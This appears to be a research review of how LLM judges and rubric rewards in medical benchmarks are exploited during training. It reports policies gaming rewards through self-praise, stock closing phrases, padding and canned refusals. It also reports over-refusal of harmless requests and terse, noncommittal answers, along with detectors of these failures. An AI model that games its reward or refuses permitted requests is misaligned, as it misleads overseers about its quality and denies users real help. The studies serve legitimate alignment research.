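A judge asked to score completeness must decide what a complete answer contains, unless a rubric written for that question specifies it. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested judges on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, most of which had an official answer, detailed scoring criteria or both. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, and these six configurations then graded all the answers.

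Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74, where +1 means that longer answers always scored higher and 0 means no relation. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters against 230) and scored almost the same on average (0.875 of full marks against 0.868).

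Lin explains this as an aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are compared as wholes. A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose a brief writer needs 100 characters to meet each criterion and a wordy writer needs 230. Each writes three answers to the same question:

| Criteria met | Brief writer's length | Wordy writer's length |
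|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 230 |
| 2 | 200 | 460 |
| 4 | 400 | 920 |

The judge gives one point per criterion and ignores length. Across the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is still +0.72, because each writer has to write more to meet more criteria. But one writer writes 2.3 times as much as the other and gets the same average score. Length is therefore a good sign of coverage only among answers in the same style.

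Luna's results support this reading. Its average score rose from 0.790 at low reasoning effort to 0.934 at high effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed. The comparison between Luna and Sonnet is weaker evidence because Sonnet wrote all the long answers. Their content could have been slightly worse, and their length could have made up the difference in score. No human scored the answers to check this.

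It is also unclear how far the result applies to medical rubrics. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria but left any official answer in place, and the judges agreed with each other as well as before. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell sharply and scores rose by 0.074. Lin did not test judges that have the criteria but no official answer, which is how HealthBench judges work.

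If Lin's explanation holds for medical rubrics, even a judge with no bias toward length would reward a policy for writing more, because extra text can meet more of the criteria that check whether an answer includes something.

### The length adjustment in HealthBench

OpenAI now corrects for length after the judge has scored an answer. The correction first appeared in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 conversations written by physicians:

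adjusted score = s − c(length − 2,000)

Here s is the rubric score for one conversation, where 1 is full marks. Length is the number of characters in the final answer, excluding any hidden reasoning. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose points, and shorter ones gain them.

A 4,400-character answer is 2,400 characters over the reference length. With the smaller constant it loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100. With the larger constant it loses about 19. A 1,400-character answer gains about 2 points with the smaller constant and about 5 with the larger.

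This penalty discourages text that meets no criterion, but it does much less to discourage text that meets an easy one. In the car accident rubric described earlier, restating that the pain followed an accident earns 8 of 233 points, or 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. If OpenAI's formula applied to that rubric, it would deduct about 0.2 points for a 60-character restatement with the smaller constant and 0.5 with the larger. The restatement could run to more than 1,100 characters before the smaller penalty cancelled the gain, or more than 400 before the larger one did.

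The adjustment also does not depend on the order of the points in an answer. Moving the advice to call 911 from the end to the first line changes neither the length nor the penalty.

### Tuning answers to the adjusted score

*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of developers responding to the adjustment. MDIA is a medical system in which one Gemini model gathers evidence, others reason about the case and write the answer, and a last one checks it. The developers changed the prompts and software without training the models.

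Cruz and Rey-Blanco first looked at how scores varied with length across the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000, the length penalty was larger than the points gained from the extra text. They attribute the low scores of short answers to missing clinical facts, although short answers may also have been given to different kinds of questions.

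They then told the writing model to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the checking model to trim the main text to 3,000. The instructions were to cut filler and keep clinical details such as doses, thresholds and warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The adjusted score rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272 with GPT-5.4 as the judge but fell from 0.6771 to 0.6585 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

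GPT-5.4, like Gemini, gave the shorter answers less credit for their content. Its adjusted score rose by 0.011 only because cutting 1,594 characters reduced the length penalty by 1,594 × 0.0000294 = 0.047. The score before adjustment must therefore have dropped by about 0.036.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap preserved the clinical content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. But an answer could lose one or two criteria and still score above zero, so it would not appear in that count. Both changes in the final score were also smaller than the estimated sampling error of 0.023.

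OpenAI's length penalty was meant to stop length from inflating scores, but here it became a target itself. It may have led to clearer answers, but no clinician compared the two versions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco themselves doubt that the penalty measures quality, since it also applies to references, caveats and contraindications that a patient may need. They suggest having clinicians check how quality varies with length and leaving references out of the character count.

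### A safety gate that comes before the length adjustment

In November 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, introduced a benchmark that combines a length adjustment with a gate. Physicians wrote 1,217 open-ended items, some describing a standard clinical scenario and others presenting a real laboratory report. The rubric for each item lists expected content, which earns points, and can also list safety-critical errors. A single such error sets the score for that item to 0. Otherwise the score is

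max(0, s − β(length − L₀))

where s is the share of available points earned and β is 0.0000575. The reference length L₀ is the median answer length, which was 1,151 characters for the standard scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports.

The gate still applies after the length adjustment. Without it, a 730-character answer to a laboratory report could contain a dangerous error, score zero for content and still receive 0.058 for being 1,000 characters shorter than the reference.

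To estimate β, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the items. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Averaged over both models and both kinds of item, scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so β reflects extra coverage along with any preference for length. When Zhao and colleagues applied the adjustment to all ten models in the benchmark, the ranking stayed the same on the laboratory reports and changed only a little on the standard scenarios.

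How much this gate protects a patient depends on which errors the physicians listed. These errors include changing a laboratory value, misusing a threshold, treating a missing result as known and giving harmful advice. The only omission named in the general definition is leaving out a required calculation or correction. An answer that omits a necessary referral would normally lose the points for that recommendation but still pass the gate.

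On laboratory reports, the models avoided 95.5% of the available penalty points on average, but earned only 16.0% of the points for recommending suitable next steps.

The gate also relies on the judge, here the open model gpt-oss-120b. Zhao and colleagues compared its verdicts on a sample of 159 laboratory items with the majority view of three physicians. For safety-critical errors, its agreement score was 0.906, where 1 is perfect. Individual physicians averaged 0.930 in a similar comparison with their colleagues. The two scores are close, but an answer loses its whole score if the judge wrongly finds a safety-critical error.

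### From fixed answers to a trained policy

Tests on fixed answers measure a judge only on text the experimenters collected. A policy in training keeps producing new text and repeats what scores well, so it can find weaknesses that are rare or absent in the test set. Even a rare error can have a large effect, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose eight sampled answers deserve the same score, but the judge wrongly credits the longest with one extra criterion. That mistake would barely change an average over hundreds of fixed answers, but in training it makes GRPO strongly favour the longest answer.

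These tests cannot predict whether training will make answers longer. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the policy met more presence-based criteria, while success on criteria that require leaving something out was almost unrelated to length. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also trained a medical model on rubric rewards, but the model's average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364. The paper cautions that shorter answers can still exploit the rubric.

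Length is also not a reliable guide to harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that shortening answers during training did not restore their quality. The paper also scored deliberately edited answers before any training began.

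## Training experiments with a deliberately flawed reward

In ordinary rubric training, nobody can say exactly when a policy starts to exploit its judge, because the true quality of an answer is unknown, a judge usually has several biases, and the problem may become obvious only after training has gone wrong. Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a known flaw to the reward. They then know what the policy can exploit, how much the flaw adds to the score, and what each answer would have scored without it. This lets them measure when the scores with and without the flaw diverge, and by how much.

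*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment built for training experiments with a deliberately flawed reward.

### How CHERRL works

CHERRL uses the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, as two separate judges. The first scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the clean score. The second looks only for one chosen feature. The policy's reward is

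proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if not. A stock phrase can therefore earn as much as half of a perfect rubric score.

The experimenters chose four features to reward: particular words, a warm or reassuring tone, a fixed three-part format, and self-praise, such as a closing statement that the answer fully meets the user's needs. On medical questions, the rewarded wording was a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask". They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with explicit constraints. Each of the eight runs rewarded one feature on one dataset.

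CHERRL uses two signals to date the onset of hacking. One is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in 20% of answers. The other is the share of answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. The onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, pass set thresholds. Any single choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest results as a range.

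The second signal adds less information than it seems to, because an answer with the feature reaches 0.99 with a clean score of only 0.49, while an answer without it needs a nearly perfect clean score. Answers with the feature are therefore bound to be overrepresented in the high-scoring group. Both signals can appear without any fall in the clean score. The onset is best read as the point where about a fifth of all answers contain the feature.

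Six of the eight runs produced hacking, in which the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell:

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset, in training steps (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
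| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced the rewarded tone or format on those tasks, and so would have needed longer to discover the bonuses.

### Why the policy finds some flaws sooner

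The odds ratio in the last column measures whether a feature tended to appear in successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5.

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successful answers) / (odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers)

An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both groups. Self-praise on HealthBench had an odds ratio of 0.57, the same as a feature that appears in 12.5% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones.

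Within each dataset, features with lower ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO reinforcing whole answers. A feature that often appears in good answers is therefore reinforced by their clean scores as well as by the bonus, whereas low clean scores counteract the bonus for a feature that tends to appear in weak answers.

The evidence for this is weak, because there are only three hacked runs per dataset, and three features would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The ratios are also noisy. Three runs that differed only in the size of the bonus gave ratios of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87 for particular words on HealthBench. Rarity, which the ratio does not measure, could also explain some of the delay. A bonus of 0.5 is large enough to outweigh most differences in clean score, so self-praise may have taken more than 400 steps to spread mainly because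 the policy hardly ever praised itself at first.

Either explanation suggests that a policy would quickly find a reward for detail, although this is an inference because CHERRL did not test length or detail. Among ordinary answers, the more detailed ones often meet more criteria, so the odds ratio for detail is probably above 1. Detail isn't rare either, since some answers in almost any group will contain more of it than others. Exploitation would also be harder to detect, because a clean judge gives credit for an extra fact that meets a criterion but not for an invitation to ask more questions. The clean score would rise along with the proxy reward, and the gap between them could stay small while the answers became padded.

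Changing the size of the bonus changed when the hacking began but did not prevent it. For particular words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually spread fast, increasing by at least 40% within 100 steps in every hacked run except the one with the three-part format. In that run, the share of high-scoring answers with the feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When simply asked to use each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the format in 66% of 300 trials and the other three features in 95% to 100%. A policy can therefore be slow to exploit a flaw because it can't easily produce what the flaw rewards.

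### What the planted flaws cost

After training, Wang and colleagues tested the HealthBench policies on HealthBench and the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following:

| Training | HealthBench score | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted feature | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Tone | 43.2 | – |
| Three-part format | – | 27.3 |
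| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, the self-praise policy finished 11.3 points below the policy trained without a planted feature and 6.7 points below the untrained model. The other two hacked policies improved a little, but less than they could have. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking more strictly, requiring the trained policy to do worse than the policy it started from. By that definition, only the self-praise policy would count as reward hacking on HealthBench, while all three VerInstruct policies would count.

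On both datasets, self-praise was the last feature the policy learned and the most damaging, so a training run can look healthy for 400 steps and still end badly.

General benchmarks did not reliably reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers to difficult requests, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without any bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may favour the same habits that the planted bonus encouraged.

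In all of these comparisons, "clean" means only that the score contains no planted bonus. Two of the paper's authors checked the clean judge by scoring answers from 24 evaluation steps themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Because they used the same rubrics, this check showed how accurately the judge applied them but didn't test whether high-scoring medical answers were good. Some of the rise from 42.8 to 47.4 could come from the padding that rubrics reward.

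### Finding the onset in training logs

Knowing when reward hacking began also makes it possible to test methods for detecting it. CHERRL's detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards in the training logs, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, measures how common that change is at several points in training, and then narrows down the step where it began.

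The best version, using Qwen3.5-plus, detected hacking in all six hacked runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where it put the onset at step 383 instead of 301. That estimate was still within the wide range that the 12 threshold combinations had produced. A general coding agent using the same model was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, judging each step separately. It raised no alarm on any of the three HealthBench runs, and giving it the rewards did not help.

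The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than what caused it. On HealthBench, it cited the planted closing phrase as evidence but labelled the exploit "length inflation". It also worked from complete logs after training, when the exploit was already widespread and easier to recognise. Every run contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

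### A safety score can reward refusal

CHERRL adds an unwanted bonus to a reasonable score. A reward without such a bonus can also fail if it measures the desired quality crudely. For instance, refusals are usually safe, so a reward for safety may teach a policy to refuse harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes this behaviour, called over-refusal, as a common result of safety training.

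In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with questions about images. The model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on example answers, then trained them with GRPO on increasingly sophisticated rewards.

The outcome-only reward checks the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and pays according to the type of question:

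| Question | Refusal | Any other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The right behaviour gets the higher reward when a question is clearly risky or clearly harmless. But when the policy cannot reliably tell the two apart, refusing has the higher expected reward if the question has more than a one-in-three chance of being risky. For ambiguous questions, refusing always gets the higher reward.

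The reward also does not measure an answer's content. It deducts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 to any reply longer than five words. A six-word reply to a harmless question therefore earns 1.54 points even if it is useless, while a helpful 100-word answer earns 0.60.

The answer-aware reward adds up to 3 points for words that the reply shares with a reference answer. It also scores refusing an ambiguous question slightly lower than answering it. The evidence-aware reward keeps these terms and adds credit for naming things visible in the image, based on a prepared list of about 19 items per image. It also deducts points for content words found in neither the reference answer nor the list.

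A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as a held-out judge. It labelled a reply as hacking if the reply refused without good reason, ignored the question, fell back on a stock refusal or otherwise looked safe without being useful. An appropriate refusal did not count. For policies trained and tested without ambiguous questions, these were the percentages of replies labelled as hacking:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
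|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Adding ambiguous questions raised both the refusal rate and the hacking rate, especially under the outcome-only reward, where the hacking rate reached 48.1% for the smallest model and 39.3% for the next smallest.

These percentages don't show how much of the problem training created, because the policy may have given some bad answers from the start. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculated the hacking rate among replies that earned more reward than the starting policy's reply to the same question. In several settings, this rate was higher than the overall one, which they take as proof that training created new failures. The result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the starting policy's replies to those questions may already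 have been failures.

A direct comparison of replies from before and after training gives stronger evidence. The judge scored both sets on a scale from 0 to 10. Under the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's replies got worse. The largest model was therefore less prone to hacking than the smallest, but the reward still made it worse overall.

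Under the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every model size, but between 26% and 42% of replies got worse, depending on the size. This comparison included no ambiguous questions, so the average improvement probably came from checking replies against a reference answer.

The evidence-aware reward resembles a presence-based criterion, because a reply can earn credit by naming an object without using it to answer the question. Its hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than the answer-aware reward's. For the smallest model, that is only about 7 replies out of 320, but the rate was higher at all four model sizes.

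A separate experiment on charts replaced the word matching with a judge that could see the image. There, adding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the reward can check it reliably. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checking method, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

All of these rates depend on one held-out judge from the same model family as the policies, without large-scale human ratings to confirm its verdicts.

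### Paying for one exact refusal

As a stress test, Yao and colleagues made the flaw as easy to exploit as possible. The reply "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, whatever the question. Other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned −1. Replies over 15 words lost 0.5 points for every five extra words, so a 100-word answer to a harmless question would score −9.5.

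The experiments compared three training algorithms: GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others in its group. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes, and RLOO produced 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. After RLOO training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave worse replies than before to 86.1% of harmless questions.

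These rates understate how far the policies moved towards the stock phrase. Some of the questions were risky, so the phrase was sometimes the right reply, and even a policy that always used it might not reach 100%.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's relative resistance to the way it rescales rewards. Suppose one reply in a group of eight is a refusal that uses the exact phrase, and the other seven are 100-word answers. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65 however large the reward for the phrase is. A gated reward produces the same advantage when only one answer in the group passes. RLOO in its usual form does not divide by the standard deviation, so the refusal's advantage is the full reward difference of 14.5. GRPO's resistance in this test may not carry over to rubrics, where the same rescaling magnifies small differences between answers.

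### Over-refusal and terse answers in text models

The same failure appears with text alone and a much more capable safety judge. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using one of the *Qwen3Guard* models, which classify text as safe, unsafe or controversial, to train Qwen3-4B. The simplest reward was 1 if both the reasoning and the answer were safe and 0 otherwise. The training prompts were all harmful, so refusing never lowered the policy's reward.

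With its reasoning mode off, the policy's safety rate rose from 47.5% to 99.7% according to a separate judge, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With reasoning on, the refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 95.2%.

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so a policy that correctly refused only the harmful prompts would still have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported rate covers the whole set, however, the policy with reasoning off must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. As in CHERRL, general benchmarks showed little sign of a problem. The policy's scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed, and its win rate on Arena-Hard fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%.

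The developers then tried a hybrid reward. A separate model scored helpfulness, and the developers capped the reward at −10 for unsafe replies and −5 for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3% with reasoning off and 6.2% with it on. Safety also fell, by an amount that depended on the judge. With reasoning off, one judge rated 98.1% of the replies safe, but another, which had rated 99.7% of the earlier policy's replies safe, rated only 86.5% safe.

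Kim and Kumar also mix harmless prompts with harmful ones during training and reward helpful answers to the harmless ones, so that a model can no longer score well by refusing everything. OpenAI has multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score for a similar purpose.

A policy can also become unhelpful without refusing outright. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist users who build up to a harmful request over several messages. Their reward used a judge to rate how far a reply complied, whether it had substance and how harmful it was. Without an adjustment for length, the policy's answers shrank until they conveyed almost nothing, even when it should have helped. Short, noncommittal answers still earned partial credit and avoided most of the risk of a harm penalty that came with substantive ones.

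The remedy was to multiply positive rewards for helpful or cautious answers by

length factor = 0.7 + 0.3 × min(answer length / reference length, 1)

An answer one tenth as long as the reference keeps 73% of its reward, and one as long as the reference or longer keeps all of it. Miah and colleagues report and explain the collapse without giving figures, so readers cannot tell how severe it was or how much of the recovery came from the length factor.

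This adjustment works in the opposite direction to HealthBench's length penalty, because here each added sentence mainly risks punishment, which pushes the policy to write less. A length penalty would make that problem worse.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

An experiment with a planted flaw shows that a policy can exploit it, but not how often ordinary judges contain flaws that matter. In CHERRL, six of eight runs were hacked, but this is not an estimate of the failure rate in real training, because the experimenters chose bonuses that were large and available on every prompt. The smallest bonus was 0.3, far more than most single criteria are worth. A natural error might raise the reward by only a few hundredths, or appear only in questions about one disease.

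A judge's natural flaws also come in combinations. A judge may favour length, confidence and tidy headings at once, and a policy that learns one of these habits may become more likely to learn another. Each CHERRL run had only one planted feature, and Wang and colleagues leave combinations to later work.

The planted features were easy to recognise on the surface, which probably helped the detection agent. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that, in programming tasks, models more reliably detect hacks with a clear surface pattern, such as editing a test file, than code that meets the specification but misses its purpose. A stock closing phrase resembles the first kind, while a medical answer that includes every listed fact but buries the urgent advice is closer to the second. The agent's success with phrases is therefore weak evidence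 that it would notice such an answer.

A natural flaw has no clean score to compare against, so a stronger judge's score is usually used instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge shifts all its scores equally, so the sign of hacking is a gap between the judges that widens during training. But the stronger judge can also be wrong. If both judges give credit for the same padding, their scores can rise together and the hacking won't show up in the gap.

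## Training against one judge and checking with others

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment with held-out judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by models.

Each subject had two training runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but only as a check and not for training.

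On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. It gave credit when the majority did not on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects and gave credit when the majority did not on about 5%.

When the panel and the strong training judge disagree, the panel isn't necessarily right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical and science experts on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and the strong judge came as close to the experts as the panel did. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge just over 80, and the weak training judge about 75.

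### How much of the new credit is wrong

A policy's score can rise because its answers improve or because it finds more of the judge's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at credit the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated

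exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. These were the results on 300 test prompts per subject:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
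| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the judge was giving most of its new credit for things the panel agreed were missing. Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores.

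The rate is conservative in one respect, because a criterion is left out of the numerator if even one panel judge accepts it. But the rate could also rise without any new exploitation. A criterion that goes from met to unmet and back counts as newly credited again, and once real improvement slows, a larger share of new credit will come from these fluctuations and from ordinary judging errors. The flat rates under the strong judge don't rule this out, since those policies were still improving late in training.

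The scores are better evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then slipped to 0.360. The policy's HealthBench score, judged by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and ended at 0.316.

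The weak-judge policy therefore lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench, but its final score was still well above the untrained model's. Under the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, these scores would not show reward hacking.

### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described each failure in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three kinds of failure. The table pairs each kind with an invented medical example.

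| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drug's main side effect and when to stop taking it. The answer gives only the side effect. |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to seek care the same day. The answer calls the symptom worrying, and the judge infers the advice. |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks how kidney disease changes the dose. The answer discusses dosing in general. |

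The most common error, accounting for 32.9% of all cases, was giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. The judge had been explicitly instructed to mark a criterion as not met if any part was missing. The missing half can be the important one for a patient, as when an answer names a dangerous symptom but doesn't say what to do about it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general. But the sorting method may have contributed to the similarity. GPT-5.4 was itself on the panel, and it was told to explain why the training judge had been fooled, so it could not report that the panel was wrong.

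### A better judge and a worse answer

Fewer judging errors did not guarantee better answers. The panel compared the original model with the model trained against the strong judge on 500 medical prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when rating the answers without it.

The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

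| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This result is surprising because judges without question-specific criteria often favour long answers, and the trained model's answers were almost three times as long. The judges' instructions probably explain part of it. The judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These preferences are sensible for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers.

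The policy trained with the strong judge in science came closest to matching its original version, but it still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. According to GPT-5.4 alone, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, and training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science.

On HealthBench prompts, which the policy had not trained on, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 and its safety rating rose by 0.03. Among prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the trained model scored higher on the rubric while the judges without the rubric preferred the original on 33.0% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70.4% of RubricHub prompts.

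### What the rubrics pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which require an answer to include something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or to leave something out, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fit neither group. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. None of the criteria had a negative weight, so adding a false or irrelevant sentence rarely lowered the policy's score.

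HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of its weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. That may be one reason the reversal was milder there.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. These criteria carried 8.4% of the weight, and the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's safety rating did not rise. A stock sentence about seeing a doctor can meet such a criterion on almost any prompt without specifying which of the patient's symptoms is urgent or how soon to act.

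Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of +0.53), make more factual claims (+0.44) and make more false ones (+0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to have contained more mistakes because they made more claims.

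This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Length, coverage and the number of claims all grew during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the others. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of the criteria and training again. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the categories or adding criteria that target specific faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, attributing much of the problem to summing the criteria.

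### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Calculating the exploitation rate requires running three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities.

The method relies on the fact that a model scores much higher on a rubric when it can read it. The panel gave the untrained model 0.25 on the medical prompts, but 0.75 when the model's instructions included the criteria. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The gap between the scores with and without the rubric measures how far the policy has learned to write as if it could read the rubric.

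At each check, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The experimenters then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely without the rubric. If the average is −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to give such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards 0.

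In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was closest to 0 within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score didn't help decide when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

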